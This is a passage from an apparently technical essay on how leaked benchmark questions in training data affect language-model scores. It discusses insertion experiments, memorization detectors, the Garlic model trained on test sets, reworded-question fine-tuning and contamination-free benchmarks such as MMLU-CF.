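The closest match to the DCLM-Baseline runs is a set of models from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, after removing 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. For each model, they trained a second version on data that also included passages, biographies and test questions, including MMLU's, each inserted 0 to 256 times. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

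For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. This result isn't reported for MMLU. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies generally had less effect. When the questions were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the finished model didn't retain them.

Wei, Li and colleagues later tested how well detectors could tell from the larger model's predictions which MMLU questions had been inserted into its training data. They drew one inserted and one uninserted question at random and checked how often a detector gave the inserted one the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four simple detectors were right 53% to 56% of the time for questions with one copy in 500 billion tokens, 68% to 79% with 16 copies, and almost always with 64 or more. One copy of an MMLU question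 evidently has very little detectable effect on the predictions of a model this size.

Comparing the twins also shows that leaked questions mostly didn't help models answer other questions from the same test. Wei, Godbole and colleagues saw small gains on unseen questions from PopQA and, in some settings, from HellaSwag, but losses on WinoGrande. This supports the bound's assumption that leaks don't change accuracy on clean questions.

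The gap between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu nearly vanished when Li and colleagues scored the answer texts instead of the letters. Leaks might still explain a gain that appears only with letters, because memory of a leaked question can be tied to its format and may not help in another. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted WinoGrande questions into training data as multiple choice and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, the model did worse on them than on questions it had never seen.

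Developers could use deliberate insertion to correct their own scores. Wei, Li and colleagues propose adding some test questions to the training text at random and using them to learn what a memorized question looks like. Each result on the test then counts as

m × c + (1 − m) × y,

where m is the estimated probability that the model memorized the question, c is the estimated probability that it would have answered correctly anyway, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with m = 0.9 and c = 0.4 counts as 0.46. Ten inserted questions are enough to calibrate m, but estimating c takes far more data. The method is also weakest for questions with one or two copies, which the detectors can hardly recognize, though those leaks matter least.

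### Gaperon-Garlic

Godey and colleagues went further and trained a model, Garlic, on whole test sets. They took Gaperon-Pepper, an 8-billion-parameter model whose training text already included the training sets of some benchmarks, and made test questions a large share of the text in its final stage of training. Some questions had their answer options shuffled. At the highest shares, training repeated the test sets several hundred times.

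| Test | Pepper | Garlic |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 52.0 | 64.9 |
| MMLU, with no examples | 43.4 | 62.1 |
| CareQA (medicine) | 39.4 | 54.8–56.3 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 33.1–36.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 74.0 | 74.1–75.0 |
| ANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | 40.5 | 39.8–41.2 |

The last four tests were not in the added data, and their ranges cover three versions of Garlic with different shares of test questions.

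Training on the entire MMLU test set raised Garlic's score by 12.8 points, slightly less than the 13.5-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. It seems implausible that accidental copies of a quarter of the test would raise a score by more. But Garlic's gain isn't an upper limit. A 24-billion-parameter version went from 52.2% to 79.8%, and some of the models that Bordt and colleagues trained correctly answered over 95% of the questions inserted most often. Godey and colleagues think the ordinary text in Garlic's final training stage kept it from memorizing everything.

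The CareQA result is more surprising. Garlic gained about 16 points on a test it had not trained on, so memorized answers can't explain the gain. The added questions may have taught it some medicine, since MMLU has several medical subjects. They also gave it a lot of practice with multiple choice. Pepper scored 8.7 points higher on MMLU with solved examples than without them, while Garlic scored only 2.7 points higher, as one would expect if Garlic had already learned the format.

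So a large part of the apparent benefit from leaked questions in Garlic's MMLU score may be the same effect as fine-tuning on practice questions. This also means a gain on a fresh exam doesn't prove that a model's training text was free of leaks.

### Training on reworded questions

None of the removal experiments dealt with reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of such copies by fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on half of a benchmark and testing its accuracy on both halves. They used MuSR (reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short Python exercises). For each, they trained the model on either exact copies or semantic duplicates, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5.

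| Test | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Duplicates: seen half | Duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions it had never seen in any form. Comparing the leaked half of the questions with the clean half would have shown no difference and so missed the entire effect. Training on semantic duplicates also added 7 points on unseen MBPP exercises, but it didn't help on ZebraLogic, where one way of rewriting the puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on texts that merely resembled the test questions did not produce comparable gains.

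These models were trained on little besides the duplicates, which is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR questions, four per question, a rate they had estimated from real data for MBPP. In all three models they tested, accuracy on the unseen half ended up 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates. For Olmo 3, this was partly because the model without duplicates got worse during training.

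Every MuSR story calls for the same kind of reasoning, so practice on some stories helps with the rest. On MMLU, knowing which artery feeds the parathyroid glands doesn't help with a question about the meat in a sandwich. Leaked MMLU questions should therefore do less to raise scores on unseen ones, apart from giving the model practice with the format.

Training on reworded MMLU questions seems to help models answer the originals when it happens in fine-tuning, but not in pretraining. Spiesberger and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments by Yang and colleagues, which included MMLU, as showing that training on reworded questions raises scores on the originals. Wei, Godbole and colleagues instead added paraphrases of MMLU questions, written by GPT-4.1 mini, to pretraining text, and the resulting models could not answer the originals. The second result is more relevant here because quality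 filters work on pretraining text. However, those models were trained on 100 billion tokens, and a larger model might be able to answer the originals after training on paraphrases.

### Questions the model can't have read

The most direct way to rule out memorized answers is to ask questions that were not in the training text. Microsoft researchers tried to do this with MMLU-CF, released in December 2024. They collected new questions, reworded them, shuffled the options and sometimes replaced an option with "None of the other choices". They published half of the 20,000 questions and kept the other half secret. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the secret half, compared with about 88% on MMLU.

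GPT-4o's drop of nearly 15 points can't be attributed to leaks alone, because the new questions may be harder and the option "None of the other choices" makes it more difficult to guess from partial knowledge. For judging a filter, the size of the drop matters less than whether it is the same for both models. Suppose two models score 50% and 40% on MMLU. If they score 42% and 32% on the new test, the filter's 10-point gain remains. If they score 36% and 32%, the gain has shrunk to 4 points, and leaks are a likely reason.

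Small models often score too close to 25% on MMLU-CF for such a comparison to show anything, as happened to Busa-Fekete and colleagues.

Rewritten versions of MMLU are easier to find but less independent of the original test. MMLU-Pro reuses many MMLU questions and adds more answer options. In the 30-billion-parameter experiment by Kim and colleagues, further training on 200 billion tokens that included filtered web text raised MMLU-Pro from 44.5% to 48.8%, a slightly larger gain than from 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture. On MMLU, the filtered text produced only 70% of the longer run's gain. If its benefit had come from memorized MMLU questions, one would expect it to compare better with the longer run on MMLU than on MMLU-Pro. But MMLU-Pro questions also leak, and a model that has memorized the right answer can still pick it out of ten options.

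Translating a question changes all of its wording, which may be why removing matching documents hardly changed the lead that Messmer and colleagues measured in French. A developer who lacks the resources to write new questions could have the existing ones translated into a language the model handles well, then check whether the filter's gain remains.
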